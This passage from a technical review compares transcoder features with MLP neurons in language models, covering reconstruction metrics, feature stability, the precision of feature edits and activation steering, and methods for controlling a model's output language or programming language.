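Dunefsky and colleagues also compared transcoder features with neurons, on a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had shown that MLP layer 10 is important for this task. They ranked the layer's neurons and the transcoder's features by how much their activations varied over 100 such prompts. They then kept the top $k$, set the rest to zero, and measured how much more probability the model gave to later years than to earlier ones.

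With fewer than 24 units, features did better than neurons. Recovering most of the original performance took only a handful of features but many more neurons. The top features also had a simple function, since each was active on a range of starting years and promoted the years that followed. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. This feature promoted all the years about equally, which worked against the distinction the task requires. It ranked high because its activation varied a lot, so large variation doesn't make a feature useful. The effect of editing a group of features may also depend heavily on one harmful feature.

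More recent work suggests that such comparisons were unfair to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that Arora and colleagues (2026) applied attribution methods developed for transcoders directly to neurons, and that in some settings the resulting circuits were as sparse and faithful as those built from learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski then asked what a transcoder adds when the neurons are properly prepared.

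Their preparation depends on the gated MLP layers of recent models, in which neuron $i$ has the activation

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w_i^{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \quad u_i = w_i^{\text{up}} \cdot x.$$

When a neuron is strongly active, $g_i$ is usually positive but $u_i$ can have either sign. The two signs tend to occur in different contexts, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units. For large positive $g_i$, $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, and the input direction that raises the activation fastest is approximately

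$$\nabla_x a_i \approx u_i\,w_i^{\text{gate}} + g_i\,w_i^{\text{up}}.$$

If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are similar in size, this points along $w_i^{\text{up}} + w_i^{\text{gate}}$ when $u_i$ is positive and $w_i^{\text{up}} - w_i^{\text{gate}}$ when it is negative. Each unit then has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, like a transcoder feature. Keeping only the most active 32 to 128 units on each token turns the MLP layer into a narrow transcoder that needs no training. In Gemma 3 4B, this transcoder has 20,480 units per layer, compared with 262,144 features in the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested.

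In a test of interpretability, a language model received ten passages for each of two units and had to match a further passage to the right unit. When the passages came from the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. When they came from the full range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse. These results fit the lower scores that neurons received in earlier work, where the passages covered the full range. They also suggest that someone editing a neuron could reduce side effects by acting only when its activation is high, although the experiment didn't test this.

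### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many nodes in attribution graphs built from neurons looked like nodes in graphs built from transcoder features. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. They looked for such features in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

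Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries but are active very often. In the second half of Gemma 3 4B, they made up 7.2% of one dictionary and 53% of the active features. With a threshold of 0.7, their share of active features ranged from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders and was over half in seven of them. With a looser threshold of 0.6, at a single layer two-thirds of the way through the model, it rose from 58% in Gemma 3 1B to 83% in Gemma 3 27B. This share therefore depends on the threshold and the layer. In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at least 38% of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers.

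A neuron's activation also predicted whether its neuron feature was active, with a median score of 0.977, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the feature was active only about a third as often as the neuron, so a transcoder may still remove some of the neuron's weaker and less consistent activations.

If a German feature in a late layer is a neuron feature, switching it off is nearly the same as switching off one neuron whenever that neuron is strongly active, and the transcoder adds little. Late layers matter because Qian and Scherrer located the choice of a particular output language other than English at layer 24 of Gemma 3 4B. A researcher can check for neuron features by comparing a feature's two vectors with those of every neuron in the layer.

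Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether neuron features capture more of the MLP layer's computation than the rest of the dictionary. They used the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. For a transcoder it is a sum over the active features,

$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{i\,:\,z_i > 0} d_i\,e_i^{\top}.$$

In the three-feature toy transcoder described earlier, the first two features are active and the sum is $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, so raising the first input coordinate by 0.1 raises the second output coordinate by 0.1.

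At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the real MLP's was about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached the same figure, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. The non-neuron features are therefore little help in predicting how this layer will respond to a small edit earlier in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not make the comparison for larger changes. No dictionary with so few active features could reach a similarity of 1, but the pruned neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than transcoders in late layers.

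One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's case studies does include ablation. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP. In an open transcoder for that layer, they found 87 features that write to the same part of the output. Of these, 63 closely matched neurons and 24 matched them less well. Removing all 87 reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of incomplete training. But removing only the 63 left accuracy at 75.2%, so removing the 24 as well lowered it by another 45 percentage points. The two groups may partly substitute for each other, in which case ablating one group at a time would understate the importance of both.

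### Reconstruction and replacement

Researchers have two common ways to measure how well a dictionary can replace an MLP layer, and these can give opposite rankings. The fraction of variance unexplained compares the dictionary's output $\hat{y}$ with the real output $y$, whose average is $\bar{y}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2}.$$

A perfect copy scores 0, and a dictionary that always outputs the average scores 1. KL divergence instead compares the model's probabilities for the next token before the replacement, $p$, with those after it, $q$:

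$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. If two tokens had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and now have 0.5 each, it is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$.

A dictionary can have a low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and still ruin the model's predictions. Suppose an MLP layer's output has two coordinates. The first accounts for 99% of the variance but has no effect on later layers, while the second accounts for 1% and determines the next word. A dictionary that reproduces only the first coordinate ruins the prediction despite an FVU of 0.01, whereas reproducing only the second leaves the prediction intact with an FVU of 0.99.

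In Gemma 3 4B, simply keeping the most active neurons did badly on both measures, with an FVU above 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear correction, which multiplies the summed output $y_k$ of the remaining neurons by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y_k + b.$$

With this correction, the pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but a much higher FVU. Their KL divergence was lower in the other models too. Adding a linear path from the layer's input, like the one in a skip transcoder, improved the FVU but not the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter for the model's behaviour.

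The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because the correction was trained partly on KL divergence itself, using text from the same corpus as the test. The standard transcoder loss has no KL term, and a transcoder might also improve with the same extra training. The correction also changes the direction each neuron writes by multiplying its output vector by $W_{\text{recon}}$, so the corrected units are no longer exactly the model's own neurons.

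Transcoders did better on some measures related to circuits. With 10 to 100 units per token, error terms accounted for less of the model's behaviour in attribution graphs built with Gemma Scope 2 transcoders than in graphs built from pruned neurons. Graphs built with TopK transcoders did not have this advantage.

### Which features reappear in a second training run

If a feature corresponds to something in the model, a second transcoder trained from different random starting weights should learn it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as stable if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other transcoder.

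In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 were stable, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. In a dictionary of about a million features, only 22,000, or about 2%, were stable, and just under half of those were neuron features. Making the dictionary about thirty times larger therefore only slightly more than doubled the number of stable features. Many non-neuron features also stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 in a dictionary of about 262,000 features, so their directions may partly reflect where training began.

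This doesn't hold equally for all transcoders. In JumpReLU transcoders with about 262,000 features, 67,000 features were stable and only 13,000 were neuron features. So at least 54,000 of the stable features were not copies of single neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open what they represent. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoders also use JumpReLU, so they may be more stable than the TopK transcoders.

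An unstable feature could still be useful. Two transcoders might divide the same German-related directions differently, so that no single feature matched but the two groups of features had similar effects. A researcher could test this by finding the German features in both transcoders, making the same edit with each group, and comparing the model's outputs.

### Broad properties and rare phrases

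Sparse probing tests how well a few units can detect a given property. For each task, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the neuron or feature whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a simple classifier on it. The 113 yes-or-no tasks covered properties such as sentiment, toxicity, code and language. On Gemma 3 4B, single neurons scored 0.877 on average and single transcoder features 0.849, where chance is 0.5. Neurons scored higher on 70 tasks, features scored higher on 18, and 25 were ties. Neurons also had the higher average in the other eight model-dictionary pairings, although the gap shrank when the classifier could use more units. For detecting a broad property such as the language of a text, a neuron may well be enough.

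Transcoders did better at detecting bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors", with negative examples that contained only one of the two words. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, eight neurons together detected the phrases almost as well as eight transcoder features. But when they took the best single unit for each phrase and looked at the text that activated it most, that text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and 0.0% for neurons.

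A group of neurons can reveal that a phrase is present even if none of them responds mainly to that phrase. This is enough to detect the phrase, but a dedicated feature gives someone editing the model a narrower target.

The result for Gemma 3 4B doesn't extend to every transcoder. On Qwen 3 4B, the phrase appeared in 21.7% of cases with a transcoder trained with a Matryoshka loss, which also requires smaller portions of the dictionary to work on their own. The figure was 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 0.6% for neurons. Transcoders may be less necessary for mixture-of-experts models, which have many more neurons but use only some of them on each token. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the figure for neurons alone was 20.1%. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders less than four times as wide as the layer they imitate, which in practice rules them out for these models.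 One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, and a typical transcoder for a model of that size has only about twice as many features.

Concepts confined to one language, such as a particular Mandarin classifier or a C++ template, are probably more like bigrams than like sentiment, because they are specific and appear in only a small part of a general corpus. If the bigram result carries over, transcoders are more likely than neurons to have a separate unit for such a concept. This inference rests on English word pairs in early layers, though, and a grammatical construction is more abstract than a fixed phrase. Neuron features were on average more than ten times as active as other features, so rare features are less likely to be neuron features and, in TopK transcoders, belong mostly to the less stable group. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model actually represents the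 bigram features that transcoders find.

They also examined one translation in detail. Given the prompt "Translation of the word 'красное'", Gemma 3 4B predicts "red". At layer 22, three neurons are active on the Russian word, and none of them is only about red. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding tokens such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had two features whose strongest activations were all on "red" and that weren't copies of single neurons. The decoder vector of one was approximately a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors,

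$$d_{\text{red}} \approx 0.68\,n_1 + 0.38\,n_2 + 0.15\,n_3 + 0.09\,n_4,$$

where $n_1$ belongs to the neuron for "red" and "transparent" and $n_2$ to the colour neuron. The sum had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's vector, compared with 0.73 for $n_1$ alone.

Editing this feature might change "red" with less effect on "transparent" than editing the first neuron would, but Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test this. The graph from the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for the same layer contained only neuron features, including a copy of the neuron that combines the two concepts. So even for the same model and layer, whether an editor has a separate unit for a concept can depend on how the dictionary is trained.

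## What happens when a transcoder feature is changed

To change a feature, a researcher runs the model on a text, records the feature's activation at a token position and chooses a new value. If feature $j$ has activation $z_j$ and the new value is $z_j'$, the edited output of the MLP layer is

$$y' = \text{MLP}(x) + (z_j' - z_j)\,d_j.$$

The model then continues from $y'$. Hanna and Ameisen change several features at once in the same way, by adding $W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$. Setting $z_j'$ to zero ablates feature $j$. Clamping holds the feature at a fixed value whatever the text, so it can switch on an inactive feature. Hanna and Ameisen also multiply activations by factors between −6 and 7, which has no effect where the feature is inactive.

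### A worked example

In the toy transcoder described earlier, the input $(2,1)$ gave the activations $(2,1,0)$, and the real MLP output was $(1, 2.5)$. The first feature's decoder vector is $(0,1)$, so ablating the feature adds $(0-2)(0,1) = (0,-2)$ to the output, which becomes $(1, 0.5)$.

Suppose that two features in the next layer have the encoder vectors $(0,1)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. The researcher wants to change the first, and the second stands for an unrelated concept. Before the edit, the MLP output contributes $2.5$ to the first and $0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3$ to the second. Afterwards it contributes $0.5$ and $1.1$. The unrelated feature has lost $1.2$ because its encoder vector overlaps the direction of the edit. If it needed at least $1.5$ to become active and had no other input, the edit would switch it off. By the attribution formula given earlier, the edit directly changes the input to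 a later feature $k$ by

$$(z_j' - z_j)\,(d_j \cdot e_k).$$

A researcher could instead replace the MLP layer with the transcoder and edit the transcoder's output. In the example, that output is $(1,2)$, and ablating the first feature turns it into $(1,0)$. This result differs from the one obtained by adding the edit to the MLP's true output by the reconstruction error, $(0, 0.5)$. Adding the edit to the true output keeps this error, so leaving a feature at its original value doesn't change the output, but $0.5$ remains in the coordinate the researcher wanted to clear. Replacing the layer removes this remainder, but it also removes everything else the transcoder fails to reproduce, even on tokens where the feature is inactive.

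### One feature is one vector

Changing one feature still means adding a vector. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) writes ordinary steering as $h' = h + \lambda v$, where $v$ is often the average activation on examples that have a property minus the average on examples that lack it. Setting $v = d_j$ and $\lambda = z_j' - z_j$ gives the edit above.

Many autoencoder features can be combined into a single steering vector, which works exactly like one computed from raw activations when the model runs. One method described in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) builds such a vector from the features whose average activations differ most between two sets of examples. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tests vectors built from 100 to 1,500 features.

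A transcoder can make an edit more precise only by providing a better direction, restricting the edit to tokens where the feature is active, or choosing a better size for each token. If a feature has activations of 0, 1, 2 and 5 on four tokens, ablation subtracts exactly those amounts. A constant vector of average size subtracts 2 from every token, which leaves −2, −1, 0 and 3. This disturbs the first token, where the concept was absent, and leaves more than half of the concept on the last.

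These advantages apply mainly to removing a concept. If a researcher wants German answers to English prompts, the feature for German output may be inactive, and multiplying an inactive feature by any factor does nothing. The researcher then has to clamp the feature or add its direction, and choose where and how strongly, as with any steering vector. Restricting an edit to certain tokens doesn't require a transcoder, because a simple classifier could switch an ordinary steering vector on and off. If a comparison restricts only the transcoder's edit in this way, it can't show that the transcoder's direction is better.

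### Where an edit loses precision

Overlap between directions is the most direct cause. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) studied how overlap affects the steering strength needed, using autoencoder features from the residual stream. For each refusal-related feature, the study looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose decoder vectors had close neighbours tended to need smaller coefficients. The rank correlation was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and weaker in the other settings.

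Khan and colleagues' explanation is that the edit also shifts neighbouring features, which add to the effect if they promote refusal too. A feature may therefore seem easy to steer partly because its neighbours shift with it, which is a disadvantage if they represent something the researcher wants to preserve. Khan and colleagues didn't measure off-target effects, so whether edits are less precise in crowded regions remains untested.

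A transcoder may also split one concept across several features. In the Qwen-3 transcoders, Hanna and Ameisen found that the rhyme "-ayed" had separate features for its vowel and its final consonant. Changing only one leaves part of the rhyme in place, and strengthening that edit to compensate increases the side effects. To change the whole concept, researchers have to find every feature involved, and each of them overlaps with other concepts.

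Later layers then respond to the edited residual stream, and they can amplify the edit. In another experiment, Hanna and Ameisen increased features for a word the model was about to write, such as "accountant", which made the correct article "an" more likely before it. The effect was much weaker when they held all other features at their original values, so most of it had passed through later features. Later layers could also counteract an edit, for example if one of them adds a signal for German whenever the text is German but the existing signal is weak. A feature's overlaps with the next layer are therefore only a partial guide to its side effects.

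Large edits also weaken what was already in the residual stream, because the model rescales the stream before each layer. Suppose the stream has length 10 and someone adds a perpendicular vector of length 20. The new length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 20^2} \approx 22.4$, so rescaling shrinks the original contents to about 45% of their former size. Negative multiples are also unusual because a ReLU feature never has a negative activation on real text.

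Khan and colleagues tried coefficients up to 20. At layer 20, they discarded about 24% of the outputs as degenerate because they were shorter than five tokens, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, or were extremely improbable under the unsteered model. Discarding them was reasonable for their question, but a measure of precision would have to count such outputs as damage.

### One layer's contribution or the whole direction

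Ablating a transcoder feature removes only what one MLP layer adds. If other layers have already written the same information to the residual stream, the model can still use it. A more drastic method is to project the direction out of the entire residual stream. For a vector $r$ and a direction $d$ of length one,

$$r' = r - (d \cdot r)\,d.$$

Suppose the residual stream measures 6 along a direction for German. Earlier layers contributed 3, a feature in the current MLP layer contributed 2, and an overlapping direction for academic citation contributed 1. Ablating the feature lowers the total to 4, which may not change the output. Projecting out the German direction lowers it to 0, but also removes the 1 that came from citation. Projection acts on every token unless researchers restrict it. Later layers can also write the direction again, so researchers may have to repeat the projection after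 each layer.

If ablating a transcoder feature doesn't change the model's output, that is only weak evidence that the feature is irrelevant, because other layers may have supplied the same information. Ablating a feature of a cross-layer transcoder removes its contribution to several MLP layers, but not what attention or the token embeddings contribute. An autoencoder feature on the residual stream responds to the sum of everything written to the stream so far, so editing it can cover contributions from many layers without changing the tokens where the feature is inactive.

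### Measuring precision

If an edit is meant to change the output language, researchers could measure its target effect as the share of answers in the requested language. They should also test prompts in languages the edit shouldn't affect, and check whether the answers are still fluent and correct. They can judge fluency by how probable the text is under the unedited model, although repetitive text can also score well.

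Researchers need to run each method at several strengths to compare methods at the same target effect. Using equal coefficients isn't a fair comparison, because two vectors of the same length can have very different effects, and a weak intervention will usually do less damage than a strong one, whatever its direction.

Combining the measures into one score can hide this trade-off. The table uses invented numbers to show this for a score that multiplies BLEU by language accuracy, the share of outputs in the requested language. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with reference translations, and here it covers only the outputs in the requested language.

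| Edit | Language accuracy | BLEU | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, strong | 90% | 20 | 18 |
| Method B | 60% | 30 | 18 |
| Method A, weaker | 60% | 35 | 21 |

The strong version of A and method B have the same product of language accuracy and BLEU, although B fails to produce the requested language in 40% of cases and A's translations are much worse. Only the third row shows which method is more precise. There, A matches B's 60% language accuracy and preserves translation quality better. If A's BLEU in that row had been 25, B would have been more precise, but the first two rows would still have tied. When BLEU covers all outputs instead, those in the wrong language score close to zero, so the product counts the same failure twice.

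### Sparse-to-sparse features

Another approach is to match interventions by how much they change the model's output overall. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, adjusted each method until steering shifted the next-token probabilities by the same KL divergence, 0.05 nats per token, then compared how far each method moved the target. Matching by KL divergence controls the total change but not its content, and Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that methods matched this way may still differ in how specific their effects are.

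The paper's transcoder takes the residual stream entering one layer and predicts the residual stream entering the next. Unlike an MLP transcoder, it has to imitate attention as well as the MLP layer. The second stage of training compares sparse features instead of full vectors. The next layer's encoder converts the prediction into features, which should match the ones that the real residual stream activates. In at least one test, Kaneko and colleagues also treat their "Transcoder" baseline as a predictor of the next residual stream, so it may not be an MLP transcoder either.

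They tested eight models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B, on two targets. For sentiment, they measured how far steering moved a classifier's average score for 50-token continuations. For truthfulness, they measured the gain in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The sparse-to-sparse method did best in 15 of the 16 model-target combinations, and its lead over every alternative was statistically significant in 12 of them. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B.

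| Dictionary | Sentiment shift | Truthfulness gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.161 | 0.331 |
| "Transcoder" baseline | 0.167 | 0.374 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.181 | 0.434 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.213 | 0.550 |

The truthfulness gains are surprisingly large for such a small shift in the output. If the gains are fractions of all questions, the last one means 55 more correct answers per hundred, so this result in particular needs replication. The "Transcoder" baseline did slightly better than the classic autoencoder in all eight models, but worse than a TopK autoencoder in the three GPT-2 models and Pythia 160M. In those four models, how a dictionary enforced sparsity mattered at least as much as whether it was an autoencoder or a transcoder.

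Kaneko and colleagues insert their dictionaries at every layer and measure steering relative to the model with the dictionaries already in place, so their scores exclude the damage from inserting them. In GPT-2 Large, inserting the sparse-to-sparse dictionaries without any steering shifted the output by 0.083 nats. The "Transcoder" baseline shifted it by 0.137 nats and increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 11.8%. Both shifts are larger than the 0.05 nats allowed for steering. Adding the edits to the model's true activations would avoid this damage. The comparison includes only sparse dictionaries, so it can't show whether any of them is better than an ordinary steering vector.

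### Planned words and Mandarin classifiers

Hanna and Ameisen used MLP transcoders and left the reconstruction error in place. They asked whether Qwen-3 models represent a word before writing it and use that representation to choose the words leading up to it. For instance, given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Ablating the features for the planned word made "an" less likely in prompts that the model had completed correctly. Multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely in prompts where the model had failed. Results on prompts that required "a" hardly changed. Changing random features had much less effect. Ablating them occasionally hurt performance, and multiplying them didn't improve it.

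In a more specific test, Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhymes in couplets. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and added the features for a different rhyme at seven times their usual activation. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of around 60%. In a separate test, they multiplied features for the end of a line by −5. Most models then rhymed in fewer than 20% of the couplets they had previously rhymed correctly. Hanna and Ameisen saw no obvious loss of fluency, judging from samples rather than a fluency score, so an edit far outside the normal range can leave the text readable.

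Steering ordinary prose was less successful. Hanna and Ameisen took features that promote a particular word and multiplied them by 3, 5 or 7 while the models continued fragments of children's stories. They counted an output as successful if it contained the word, was coherent up to that point, and had changed the preceding words to suit it. In one good example, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". In a bad one, the model wrote "a day when all the day of day day day". Even for the 14-billion-parameter model, at most 10% of outputs met all three criteria. Larger models produced the word more often but weren't more coherent. Requiring the model to adapt the context makes this test stricter than those in most steering studies, so the low figure shouldn't be taken as a general success rate for transcoder features.

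In a small experiment on Mandarin classifiers, such as *běn* for books, Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that called for different classifiers, then replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another. Larger models switched to the expected classifier more often, with the share of cases rising from 20% to 52.2%. The effect was about half as large when all other features were held fixed.

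The transcoders often had a feature for classifiers in general but none for the specific classifier. One exception was *tóu*, used for livestock. Researchers could therefore change many classifiers only by changing features for the noun, which also affects the noun itself. The model may have features for specific classifiers that the dictionary lacks, in which case their effects would be part of the reconstruction error. A dictionary can therefore lack the feature needed for a precise edit, even for a concept that may be confined to one language.

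These experiments show that transcoder features affect the output. None of them compared the features with steering vectors, so they can't show that editing features is more precise than ordinary steering.

### A transcoder trained to limit side effects

In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly compared transcoder steering with steering vectors. They replaced one MLP layer with a transcoder, without adding back the reconstruction error, and steered 256 of its features. They wanted to strengthen the model's preference for answers that accept correction by humans without making it more compliant with harmful requests.

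The transcoder was first trained specifically for steering. It had to behave like the original model when unsteered, respond to a trial steering vector, and keep answers to harmful requests close to the original ones while that vector was active. The trial vector was then discarded, and standard steering methods were fitted to the transcoder's features.

The following results are for Gemma 3 4B with a vector optimised only for the target. The harmful requests came from three datasets that Yu and colleagues hadn't used in training.

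| Condition | Preference for accepting correction | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, unsteered | 77.11% | 11.44% |
| Original model, steered | 79.74% | 42.46% |
| Transcoder version, unsteered | 78.50% | 10.85% |
| Transcoder version, steered | 79.57% | 14.42% |

The transcoder version fulfilled far fewer harmful requests than the original model at almost the same final preference. But replacing the layer had already raised the preference by 1.39 points before steering. Steering then added only 1.07 points, compared with 2.63 in the original model. Steering also added less in the transcoder version of Gemma 3 12B, 5.94 points compared with 8.87 in the original. A smaller steering effect may therefore explain some of the reduction in side effects.

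This doesn't explain the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where the same method lowered the preference in the original model but raised it by 5.48 points in the transcoder version, which also fulfilled fewer harmful requests. On this model, the transcoder version's advantage nearly disappeared with OPIUM, a steering method that itself tries to preserve the responses to harmful requests. The original model fulfilled 17.41% of harmful requests and the transcoder version 16.54%, a difference within the statistical uncertainty.

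Yu and colleagues didn't test an ordinary transcoder or a dense replacement layer with the same protective training. Either comparison could have shown whether the benefit came from the sparse features or from the training. They also measured only the kind of side effect they had trained the transcoder to prevent. For a language feature, the equivalent would be training a transcoder to keep French unchanged when someone steers German, and then testing it only on French.

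## Language control with neurons, average differences and autoencoder features

Transcoder features are worth using for language control only if they work better than simpler ways of changing a model's language. Apart from asking for the language in the prompt, the simplest methods use raw activations. A researcher can amplify one neuron or add the average difference between the model's activations on two languages. Researchers have also controlled language with features from open collections of sparse autoencoders.

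### A single neuron for C++

Much scientific software is written in C++, but language models rarely use it unless asked to. Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Steering Conceptual Bias via Transformer Latent-Subspace Activation*, gave five models 84 programming problems that didn't specify a language, and sampled 25 answers to each. They then looked for a neuron that would make one of the models, Llama 3.2 3B, answer in C++.

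The search used only the model's weights. Llama's MLP layers are gated, so each neuron has two input vectors, $w^{\text{up}}$ and $w^{\text{gate}}$. Sharma and Raman combined them into

$$w_{\text{eff}} = w^{\text{up}} \odot \sigma(w^{\text{gate}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. They passed this vector through the model's output matrix to get a probability for every token. A neuron's score was its probability for "CPP" divided by the average probability of its 100 most likely tokens. This is a rough heuristic, because the real gate depends on the input, and the direction a neuron writes comes from a different matrix.

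The highest-scoring neuron was in layer 27, the last layer. When Sharma and Raman raised its activation by a fixed amount, C++ dominated the answers to almost every problem, often at or near 100%. Amplifying the corresponding "Python" neuron produced Python almost every time.

The neuron may simply make the language label "cpp" more likely, without representing C++ in any rich sense. The output of the last MLP layer goes almost directly to the token probabilities, and in at least one of the tests, the model's answers began with a label naming the programming language. Once the model had written "cpp", it would continue in C++. Raising the probability of that label directly might work equally well.

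It's also hard to tell how much effect the amplification had, because the paper gives conflicting baselines. According to one description, Llama 3.2 3B wrote Python in about 70–80% of its answers to nearly every problem, and C++ in less than 10%. The summary for the same model gives 76.2% Java and 23.8% Python. All the summary percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 84, so they may count only the most common language for each problem. But even then, Java couldn't lead on 64 problems if Python made up most of the answers to nearly all of them. In a separate test, the prompt allowed only C++ or Python, and the model chose C++ about 73% of the time before any amplification.

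Sharma and Raman did not validate the generated code, and both programs are wrong in their example of the Gauss–Seidel method, which solves linear equations by repeated approximation. As printed, the amplified model's C++ program would not compile, because it uses a variable outside the block that declares it. Even if that were fixed, the function would never return the solution. The unamplified model's Python program ignores the right-hand side of the equations after its first pass, so on the printed example its answer shrinks towards zero instead of approaching the solution. The example therefore can't show whether amplification made the code worse.

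Sharma and Raman found the single-neuron method fragile because the best neuron and the best amount of amplification varied with the model and the wording of the prompt. They therefore switched to steering vectors computed from many examples. For each training problem, they asked the model once for C++ and once for Python, and took the difference between the resulting attention-head activations. They grouped these differences into four clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a steering vector. A small classifier (a probe) at each layer chose which vector to add.

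Their main improvement was a way of refining the probes, which raised accuracy in layers 0 to 6 from 0% to 61.5%. This is the share of test problems for which a probe picked the expected cluster, not the share of answers written in C++. It may not even mean that the probes learned to tell the clusters apart. Suppose a probe assigned every problem to one cluster, and 61.5% of the problems belonged there. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would be

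$$\frac{2 \times 0.615 \times 1}{0.615 + 1} \approx 0.76$$

for that cluster and zero for the others. Averaged over three clusters, this gives 0.254, exactly the average F1 that Sharma and Raman report for these layers. The match suggests that the early probes always gave the same answer, provided that the test problems came from only three of the four clusters. On Llama 3.3 70B, where the method used three clusters, the refined probes averaged 19.1%, below the 33% expected from random guessing.

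### The average difference as a steering vector

A simpler method uses one vector for all prompts. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, start with a set of prompts for the target, such as C++, and another for its opposite, such as Python. For each prompt, they average the residual-stream vectors at the last few tokens. They then average over the prompts in each set, which gives $\mu_+$ for the target and $\mu_-$ for the opposite. The steering vector is the difference,

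$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-,$$

and they add $\alpha v$ at every token position of one layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This is difference-in-means steering.

The vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets, so the prompts have to match in everything but language. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream tracks C++ and another tracks numerical work. If the C++ prompts average $(3,2)$ and the Python prompts $(1,2)$, the difference is $(2,0)$, which changes only the language. If the C++ prompts were also more numerical and averaged $(3,4)$, the difference would be $(2,2)$, and steering towards C++ would also steer towards numerical work. Matching the prompts can't remove properties that nearly always accompany C++, such as explicit type declarations. Changing only C++ templates would require examples that differ only in templates.

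Rahman and colleagues tested one pair of programming languages, Python and C++, and four pairs of libraries, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow or NumPy and CuPy. The models were CodeGemma 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used half of the prompts to choose the layer and strength, and the other half to test those choices. They used another language model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether each answer used the target language or library.

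Steering shifted all three models towards the targets. The effect was strongest in CodeGemma, where it often determined the choice almost completely, and weakest in Llama. Common choices such as Python and NumPy were generally easier to induce than rarer ones such as CuPy and the C++ library Boost. The vectors often worked even when the prompt asked for the opposite.

Rahman and colleagues also varied the steering strength from 1 to 4.5 when steering CodeGemma between two plotting libraries, Matplotlib and Seaborn. Stronger steering produced the target library more often, but beyond a moderate strength the answers became repetitive or incomplete. The researchers didn't test whether the code was correct, so the damage at lower strengths is unknown.

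Difference-in-means is also hard to beat for natural languages. Gurgurov and colleagues introduced CLaS-Bench in 2026 as a standard benchmark for steering a model's output language. *LangFIR* (Wong, Siddique and Sajjad, 2026) reports that, in the benchmark's results, simple difference-in-means on the residual stream consistently outperformed more complex methods. A transcoder therefore has to beat a method that requires only two sets of examples and a subtraction.

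### Finding a language's features in an autoencoder

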